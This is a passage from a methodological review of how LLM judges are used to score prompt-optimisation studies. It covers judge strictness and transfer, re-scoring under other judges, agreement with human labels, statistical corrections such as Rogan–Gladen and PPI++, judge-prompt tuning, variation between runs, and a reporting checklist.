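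Elganayni and colleagues instead emphasise how much each search's prompts improve on the starting prompts when the other judge scores them. Prompts from the lenient search gained an average of 6.7 points under the strict judge, while prompts from the strict search gained 3.1 under the lenient judge. They conclude that prompts found with a lenient judge transfer better, and they recommend using one for the search.

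This comparison changes both the prompts and the reporting judge. DeepSeek tends to measure larger gains than Qwen for the same prompts, averaging 5.4 points across all eight optimised prompts compared with 4.4. Part of the 3.6-point difference in transfer therefore comes from DeepSeek's wider spread of scores. When the same reporting judge is used for both searches, the difference is 2.4 or 2.7 points, depending on which judge is used.

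A prompt can also transfer better to another judge and still be the worse choice. For gpt-oss-120b, when each prompt was scored by the judge that had not guided its search, the lenient search's prompt gained 3.92 points and the strict search's prompt gained 3.21. But the strict search's prompt gained 4.72 points under DeepSeek, so someone who had to satisfy DeepSeek would do at least as well with that prompt.

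In the study's one search with an ensemble of judges, each answer received the lowest mark any judge gave it. With Qwen3-32B as the task model, the ensemble score rose from 45.15 to 45.94, or about 1.2 standard errors. Scored by each judge alone, the resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with Qwen and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to conflicting criticisms, since one judge objected to what answers included and the other to what they left out. That is plausible, but with only one search, the failure could also be bad luck.

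### Whether strictness explains the difference

According to Elganayni and colleagues, a strict judge's criticisms produce restrictive prompts that fit particular cases, while a lenient judge accepts a wider range of answers and so leads the search to generally useful instructions. They used only two judges, which also differ in developer, size, training and style of comment. Any of these differences could explain the result just as well as strictness.

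A judge's strictness could hardly have affected the choice of prompts if it only meant lower marks. The researchers adapted ProTeGi so that it criticises answers that score below the starting prompt's answers to the same questions under the same judge. It then keeps the prompt with the highest average score. If a judge takes five points off every answer, neither step changes, except where marks reach the top or bottom of the scale. Strictness could therefore matter only if the stricter judge also wrote different comments or was better or worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

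A judge's comments are separate from its marks. A strict judge's comments could be mainly about omissions, and a lenient judge's about unnecessary detail. The prompts also don't differ consistently between strict and lenient judges. The prompt from the lenient judge's search for Qwen3-235B, which had the largest gain in the study, includes an instruction to "refrain from unnecessary elaboration, comparative law, or academic commentary" unless the question asks for it.

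The gap between Qwen's and DeepSeek's average marks also varied. With the starting prompts, Qwen's average was 1.3 points higher than DeepSeek's for gpt-oss-120b and 6.4 points higher for Qwen3-235B. With the strict search's prompt for gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.3 points lower. The ensemble's results suggest that the judges disagreed even more over individual answers. Its average for the starting prompt was more than 10 points below DeepSeek's, so another judge must often have given an answer a lower mark than DeepSeek, the supposedly strict judge.

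Larger studies of strictness find the same irregularity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges, including Qwen3-32B, score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart, but every judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a judge's strictness is a poor guide to how well it orders the essays. On a second set of essays, in English, rewording the marking scheme changed which judges were the strictest (Kendall's tau between the two strictness rankings was 0.56).

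A judge's developer and version are also poor predictors of its strictness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that models from the same provider differ greatly in strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, switching to another version of a judge changed the average score by up to 133 points.

Zhang and Yang show why a single number may not describe a judge's strictness. When they replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge, the new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. This widened the gap between weak and strong proposals, which adding a constant to the scores can't undo. Their replacement for a Mistral judge failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score while writing a different explanation for each.

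A judge can also give high marks because it scores almost everything near the maximum. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two other Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level maths problems close to 10 out of 10, while the gpt-oss judges used more of the scale. Scores that close together would do little to help a search tell better prompts from worse ones. Qwen3-32B's averages in the legal study, between 52 and 71 out of 100, don't suggest this problem.

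The legal study's published figures also allow a rough test of some other explanations:

- Qwen's marks may have been less noisy, which would have made luck less important in choosing a prompt. Its standard errors for the starting prompts were about 13% smaller than DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek reported gains about 24% larger for the same prompts, which more than makes up for its extra noise.
- Qwen3-32B may have favoured its relatives, since it was also one of the task models. Under its grading, however, the lenient search's lead was larger for the two gpt-oss models (3.2 points on average) than for the two Qwen models (2.1).
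- Both judges may reward length. The researchers read the ten questions with the largest gains and found that every improved answer was longer than the original. They also judged these answers to be more methodical and legally plausible. They give no lengths for the whole test set, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer answers.
- Chance may have decided which search found the better prompt, because the researchers ran each one only once.

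Length and chance remain serious alternative explanations. A direct test would keep one judge model and change only how strict its instructions are, while asking for the same kind of comments, and run several searches under each version. Another test would pair one judge's scores with the other's comments to find out whether the scores or the comments matter.

This evidence does not fully support the recommendation to search with a permissive judge, but it does suggest that a much smaller judge can guide a search at least as well as a larger one. For three of the four task models, prompts found with Qwen3-32B as the judge scored higher than those found with DeepSeek-V3, even when DeepSeek-V3 did the final grading.

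### The research agent under an unrelated judge

Lumer and colleagues optimised their research agent with OpenAI models in every role, which raised a concern about self-preference. When they re-scored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges on the same tasks.

This is evidence against the idea that a shared model family created the gain, but 12 tasks are too few to estimate its size well. Across the full set of 500 tasks, the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval around each of the two gains includes zero, and the apparent increase under Claude could easily be chance.

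Much of the score was also the same under both judges because a program computes it. A program checks whether the cited pages exist and whether the citations are numbered properly, which together make up 40% of the weight. A program also usually decides whether the agent's answer is correct. Claude's opinion mattered mainly for the other 60%, which covers whether a cited page is relevant to the claim and whether the page supports it.

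One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations on those two points without seeing the judges' decisions. The agreement figures cover 45 of the pairs:

| Judge | Relevance: agreement (kappa) | Factual support: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Original OpenAI judges | 77.8% (0.23) | 80.0% (0.60) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% (0.46) | 80.0% (0.61) |

The original judges made different kinds of mistakes on the two measures. In seven of the nine disagreements on factual support, the judge accepted a source on a closely related topic that did not support the claim. In all ten disagreements on relevance, the judge rejected a source that the human accepted.

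The OpenAI judge must have been stricter than Claude on relevance, although Lumer and colleagues write that the OpenAI judges were more lenient where the two families differed. Claude disagreed with the human on only four pairs, so it must have accepted at least six of the ten sources that the OpenAI judge rejected. One family can thus be stricter on one part of a score and more lenient on another, and the effect on the total depends on the weights.

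The human check pools citations from the starting and optimised prompts, so it can't show whether the OpenAI judge's leniency on factual support favoured either prompt. The gain was larger under Claude, which weakly suggests that the leniency did not favour the optimised prompt. Separate error rates for the two prompts would test this directly, but 45 pairs are too few to estimate them well.

### Rankings of other methods and systems

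Few studies re-score several prompt optimisers, but researchers have re-scored many other comparisons. Rankings tend to stay the same when the judges have something definite to check. *User as Code* (2026) compares seven systems that give chat assistants a long-term memory, using 1,100 questions per system. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and judged every system's answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 re-scored all 7,700 answers, the ranking stayed the same on both benchmarks. On one of them, Claude scored every system 2 to 6 points lower, but the winner's lead over one rival grew from 6.1 points to 7.5.

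In *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), three judges checked the stored outputs of three systems against lists of reference points, and all three judges ranked the systems in the same order. Such agreement is fairly easy to get with only three systems, especially if their scores are far apart.

Rankings are less stable on open-ended tasks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared how four Gemini and Claude judges ranked models on two chat benchmarks. Kendall's tau between judges was 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval, but 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard, where changing from the Gemini judge to one of the Claude Sonnet judges reversed the order of about 18% to 29% of model pairs. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This may be self-preference, although some answers were cut short, which affected the results.

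*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* re-scored 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by nine models and compared the results with human votes. The votes clearly favoured one model in 23 pairs of models. The table shows how often each judge also reached a statistically clear conclusion, and how often it matched the votes.

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Clear conclusions (of 23) | Matching the votes |
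|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The larger Claude models matched the voters less well than two cheaper judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. Voters may reward presentation where a stronger model looks for mistakes, and the study has no answer key, so this result doesn't show that the larger models are worse judges. Luna's reasoning was turned off, which may explain some of its poor result.

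Adding a second judge removed errors in one combination of judges but not in another. When Luna and Haiku reached the same conclusion, they matched the human votes in seven of eight cases, compared with seven of 14 for Luna alone. Requiring Haiku's agreement therefore removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but it left a clear winner for only eight of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were both wrong about the same one, so combining them corrected nothing. Without human votes, a researcher who sees two judges agree can't tell whether the second judge has filtered out errors or repeated them.

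Judges can disagree about many individual answers and still rank models similarly, because some of their disagreements average out. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user did not ask for. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.35 to 0.46 between pairs of judges, but the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.64 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.

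*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) is closer to a prompt comparison because it tests methods for changing how a model answers. A judge from another model family re-scored nine methods on the same 50 questions. The conclusions about the methods held, but many verdicts on individual answers changed. Rewording the grading instructions changed those verdicts about as much as switching judges did. Researchers with the budget for only one extra judge can therefore learn something by having the original judge re-score the outputs under a second wording.

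## Checking the judge against people and reporting the result

Re-scoring can show that two judges give different gains, but not which judge is wrong. People have to label a sample of the outputs to find that out. Researchers can use these labels to estimate how often the judge errs on each method's outputs, and then correct the scores. But estimates from a small sample are uncertain, and the uncertainty is often larger than the gain.

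### Choosing outputs to label

1. Draw questions at random from the held-out set. For each one, collect the stored output of every method, including the starting prompt's.
2. Shuffle the outputs and remove the methods' names and the judge's verdicts.
3. Give the annotators the same marking scheme and reference answers as the judge, and have at least two people label some of the same outputs independently.
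4. For each method separately, count how many right answers the judge passed and failed, and how many wrong answers it passed and failed.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends labelling at least 30 outputs per method, with the same questions for every method. A sample that looks large enough in total can still be too small to estimate kappa for any one model. *ProactBench*, for example, had only about four labelled items for each combination of model and type of situation. Even when annotators are blinded, they may recognise an optimised prompt by the layout of its answers.

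Questions on which two methods give the same answer add nothing to the gap between them, so a team can concentrate its labelling on questions where the methods differ, as long as it records each question's chance of selection. Suppose the judge gave two methods different grades on 100 of 500 questions, and the team labels 60 of those and 60 of the other 400. Each labelled question represents about 1.7 questions where the grades differed, or about 6.7 where they matched, so a mistake found among the matching grades must count four times as much. Skipping the matching grades would miss every case where the judge wrongly gave both outputs the same grade.

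Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates the savings from a similar plan, in which people label more outputs of the kinds that the judge grades less reliably. The plan needed up to 12.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling, but only about 2% fewer when the judge's reliability varied less.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same grade. If 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that passes everything reaches 90% agreement without telling good from bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

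κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes an output. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

A good kappa doesn't show that a judge can compare two methods. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge passes 20% of method A's wrong answers but 30% of method B's. It therefore reports 62% for A and 63% for B, when the true rates are 60% and 55%. Across both methods, its raw agreement with the truth is 83.5% and its kappa is 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

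Arawjo found the same problem in real data, using the average of six language models' scores for 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. On 30 essays per topic, the average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters, a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06, which was enough to produce a false finding.

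In Arawjo's simulations with such scales, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error agrees closely with people, and with so little noise even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant. With pass/fail grades, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at 0.81 the rate of false findings could still be about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

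Readers also need to know how well people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give in to users' attacks on what they know. On 30 items, its judge's kappa with people was only 0.41 to 0.47, but people's kappa with each other was 0.40, so the low figure mostly reflects unclear cases. The judge may be no worse than a person on these items, but labels with so little agreement are a poor basis for settling a small difference in scores.

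Agreement was much higher in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity. Pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.85 to 0.89, and two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 with the human consensus. On a larger set of responses, the judges had a kappa of 0.94 with each other, which suggests they shared some mistakes.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on items on which people agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the judges matched or exceeded that level. Reaching the human level of agreement therefore does little to identify the best judge for a comparison.

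### Correcting pass/fail scores

Once a team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true rate of right answers:

true rate = (measured rate − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate).

The formula rearranges the earlier equation for a judge's pass rate, in which sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning that its sensitivity is higher than its false-pass rate.

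In the example, where the sensitivity is 0.90 for both methods, the formula recovers both true rates and puts the methods back in the right order:

- for A, (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60;
- for B, (0.63 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.55.

This correction works only because it uses each method's own error rates. If the team had labelled only A's outputs and used A's error rates for both methods, B's corrected score would be 0.43 / 0.70 = 61.4%, and its false lead would grow from 1 point to 1.4 points.

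Fiedler shows that using the same error rates to correct two models' grades can badly distort a real comparison. In the earlier biology comparison, Gemma 3 truly led Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points. Correcting Mistral Large's grades of both models with the same error rates put Gemma behind by 33 points, even further than the raw grades had. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap of −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The interval was this wide because the judge's grades barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction divided by a number close to zero.

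Finding no significant difference between the judge's error rates on two models doesn't justify using the same rates to correct both scores. In maths, the difference in Youden's J (sensitivity minus false-pass rate) between the two models could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, when the models were almost tied.

### What the correction costs in precision

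The example used exact error rates, but a real team has to estimate them. Of 100 labelled outputs from B, about 45 are wrong, so the standard error of a 30% false-pass rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 45), or 6.8 points. Each point of error in that rate shifts B's corrected score by (1 − 0.55) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.75 points. Uncertainty in the false-pass rate alone thus contributes 5.1 points of standard error to the corrected score, about the size of the gap between the methods.

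Lee and colleagues give the full variance of the corrected score:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Here p is the measured pass rate over n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-pass rate, s is the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers the team has labelled. With 500 judge grades and 100 labels per method, the standard error is 5.8 points for A, 7.3 for B and 9.3 for the gap between them. The corrected gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +23. With that much uncertainty, a team would rank the worse method first about 30% of the time.

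The team would do better to ignore the judge and use only its 100 labels, which give B's score a standard error of 5.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than using the same number of labels alone. If a method is right half the time and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the judge has to grade more than about 85% of answers correctly, even with unlimited judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

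### Combining labels with judge scores

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts with the judge's average over all the outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge grades on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its grades follow the human ones poorly. For two methods that answer the same questions, the corrected gap is

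λ × (judge's average gap on all questions) + average over labelled questions of (human gap − λ × judge's gap),

where λ is the weight on the judge. If some questions had a higher chance of selection, the second average has to weight each question by the inverse of that chance. The method also works for scores from 1 to 10, which the pass/fail formula doesn't cover.

These are the standard errors in the running example, in percentage points, with 100 labels per method:

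| Estimate | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Pass/fail formula with 500 judge grades per method | 5.8 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| PPI++ with 500 judge grades per method | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

The figures for the gap are calculated as if the two methods' outputs were unrelated, so comparing them question by question would usually give a more precise estimate. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the pass/fail formula.

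One advantage of the pass/fail formula is that it still works when the labelled outputs contain a different share of right answers from the outputs under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. This helps a team reuse old labels, but a new prompt can change the error rates too. Labelling a fresh random sample of each method's outputs avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

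PPI++ can't make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, it put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points. That ranking was correct, but the estimate was three times the true gap, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value.

### How many labels are enough

Kim and Arawjo use the same formula to plan the number of labels. If people label n of N outputs, the combined estimate is as precise as this many labels without a judge:

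n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge grades. As N grows, this approaches the limit that Dorner and colleagues found. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge grades 2,000 outputs, so 65 labels are worth 200. No number of judge grades could reduce that requirement below 60.

In the running example, ρ² is about 0.50 for A and 0.38 for B. Without a judge, distinguishing a 5-point gap from chance takes about 750 human labels per method. If the judge graded 2,000 outputs per method, the team would need about 460 labels for A and 540 for B. Most prompt-optimisation studies label far fewer outputs, so they can check for a large bias in the judge but can't confirm a small gain.

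Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the labels are worth roughly 1.5 times as many, and using the labels alone when ρ² is below 0.2. The minimum of 30 labels per method makes the statistics reliable but doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

In a simulated prompt comparison by Arawjo, the new prompt asked for plain writing and raised true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but it also made the answers shorter, and the judge favoured long ones. Over 60 questions, the judge scored the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one, even though its scores agreed closely with the human ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). Correcting the judge's scores with 15 labelled questions gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. When Arawjo repeated the simulation with 60 different random draws, the corrected results showed the improvement in only about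 63% of them.

### Tuning the judge's own prompt

When a judge's scores differ from people's, a team may rewrite the judge's instructions until agreement improves. This is a prompt search, and it can overfit the labels. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched the labels for 80% of 15 software directories. With the same prompt, the scores matched for only 51.9% of all 54 directories.

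Part of that drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. If the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, it matched only 16 of the 39, or 41%. Overfitting would lower that figure, and so would the labelling model's mistakes. The 80% was also imprecise, because even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

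Wahi also compared six versions of the judge's prompt on the 54 directories. The original matched 25 labels, and four revisions with stricter definitions, score caps or reasoning steps matched between 23 and 25. The sixth, which made the judge write its reasons before its score, matched 28. Wahi concludes that changing the order of the output works better than rewriting the marking scheme. Three more matches is weak evidence for that, though asking for reasons first takes little effort.

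*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of tuning a judge's prompt, including GEPA, to bring the judge's scores closer to human ones. The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, scored customer-service conversations from 1 to 5. Of 23 configurations, only two were among the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy for both judges, so a tuning method that suits one judge may not suit another.

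The researchers then changed the mix of conversations partway through, so that the typical human score shifted. For runs where low-scoring conversations came first, the table shows how much smaller the judge's average error was than with its untuned prompt. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Judge and tuning method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
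| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten marking scheme | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA | 53% | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma 4, selected examples only | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

Most of the benefit for GPT-5.4-nano disappeared as soon as the scores shifted, and further tuning recovered only part of it. A successful prompt search also shifts the scores, because it replaces weak outputs with better ones. A judge tuned on the starting prompt's outputs may therefore be less accurate on the optimised prompt's outputs. Kleinkop and colleagues did not test that case. They also gave the tuning methods immediate human scores for every conversation, which few teams could afford.

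The team should draw the labels it uses for tuning from several prompts and keep a separate set for validation. Arawjo warns that even informal changes, such as adjusting the judge's wording after reading a few disagreements, make the validation labels unreliable. Once validation begins, the team should not change the judge's prompt. If it does, it has to re-score every method and validate the judge on new labels.

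### Variation between optimiser runs

Running each optimiser only once can't show whether one is better than another, even with a perfect judge. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA on HotpotQA three times with the same budget and different random seeds. The final prompts scored 0.567, 0.413 and 0.402. A program scores HotpotQA answers, so no judge contributed to the difference.

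Spangher and colleagues compared GEPA with their own optimiser, which assembles prompts from short instructions and scored 0.643. It beat GEPA's best run by 0.077 and the average of GEPA's three runs by 0.183. The 95% interval for the larger lead, 0.147 to 0.219, accounts only for the choice of test questions. Treating the three scores as a sample of GEPA runs gives an interval for GEPA's average of about 0.23 to 0.69, which includes 0.643. Their optimiser's score came from a single run.

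Testing more questions would not reduce this uncertainty. If both optimisers varied as much as those three GEPA runs, each would need about 11 runs for a lead of 0.077 to equal 1.96 standard errors. Three runs give a rough estimate of the spread, so the required number could be much higher or lower.

The new optimiser's results varied less on HoVer. Spangher and colleagues twice repeated the step that chooses instructions, and the resulting prompts scored 0.539 and 0.541, compared with 0.572 for the original. The lower scores cut the optimiser's lead over GEPA roughly in half.

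Scores can also change from one grading session to another. On PUPA, where a judge supplies part of the score, the judge's scores shifted by about 0.2 between two sessions in August 2026, which is larger than the new optimiser's 0.047 lead over GEPA on that task. Prompts that Spangher and colleagues tested on AIME in July scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower in September, even though AIME has definite answers. They therefore compared only scores from the same session.

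### What a report should state

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting results from language-model judges. A report on prompt optimisation needs most of their items and some of its own:

- the exact versions and reasoning settings of the task model, optimiser model, search judge and reporting judge, with the dates of use, and which model a "stronger" judge is stronger than;
- the judges' full prompts, scales and reference answers, the treatment of ties and refusals, and the labels used for any tuning;
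- any family relation between a judge and the task model, the optimiser model or the source of worked examples;
- held-out scores for the starting prompt and every competing method, all from the same reporting judge in the same session;
- the number of searches per method, their seeds and budgets, the score from each one, and how the team chose the prompt that it reports;
- a confidence interval for each gap, with a statement of whether it covers the choice of questions, the human labels, repeated grading and repeated searches;
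- the gap under at least one other judge, preferably from an unrelated family;
- who labelled the outputs, how the team sampled and blinded them, how well the annotators agreed with each other, and the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate for each method with intervals;
- the raw and corrected scores side by side, with a correction method that the team chose before seeing the results, and a weaker claim if the judge's error rates are poor or differ sharply between methods;
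- the prompts, stored outputs, judge verdicts and human labels, so that other researchers can re-score the comparison.
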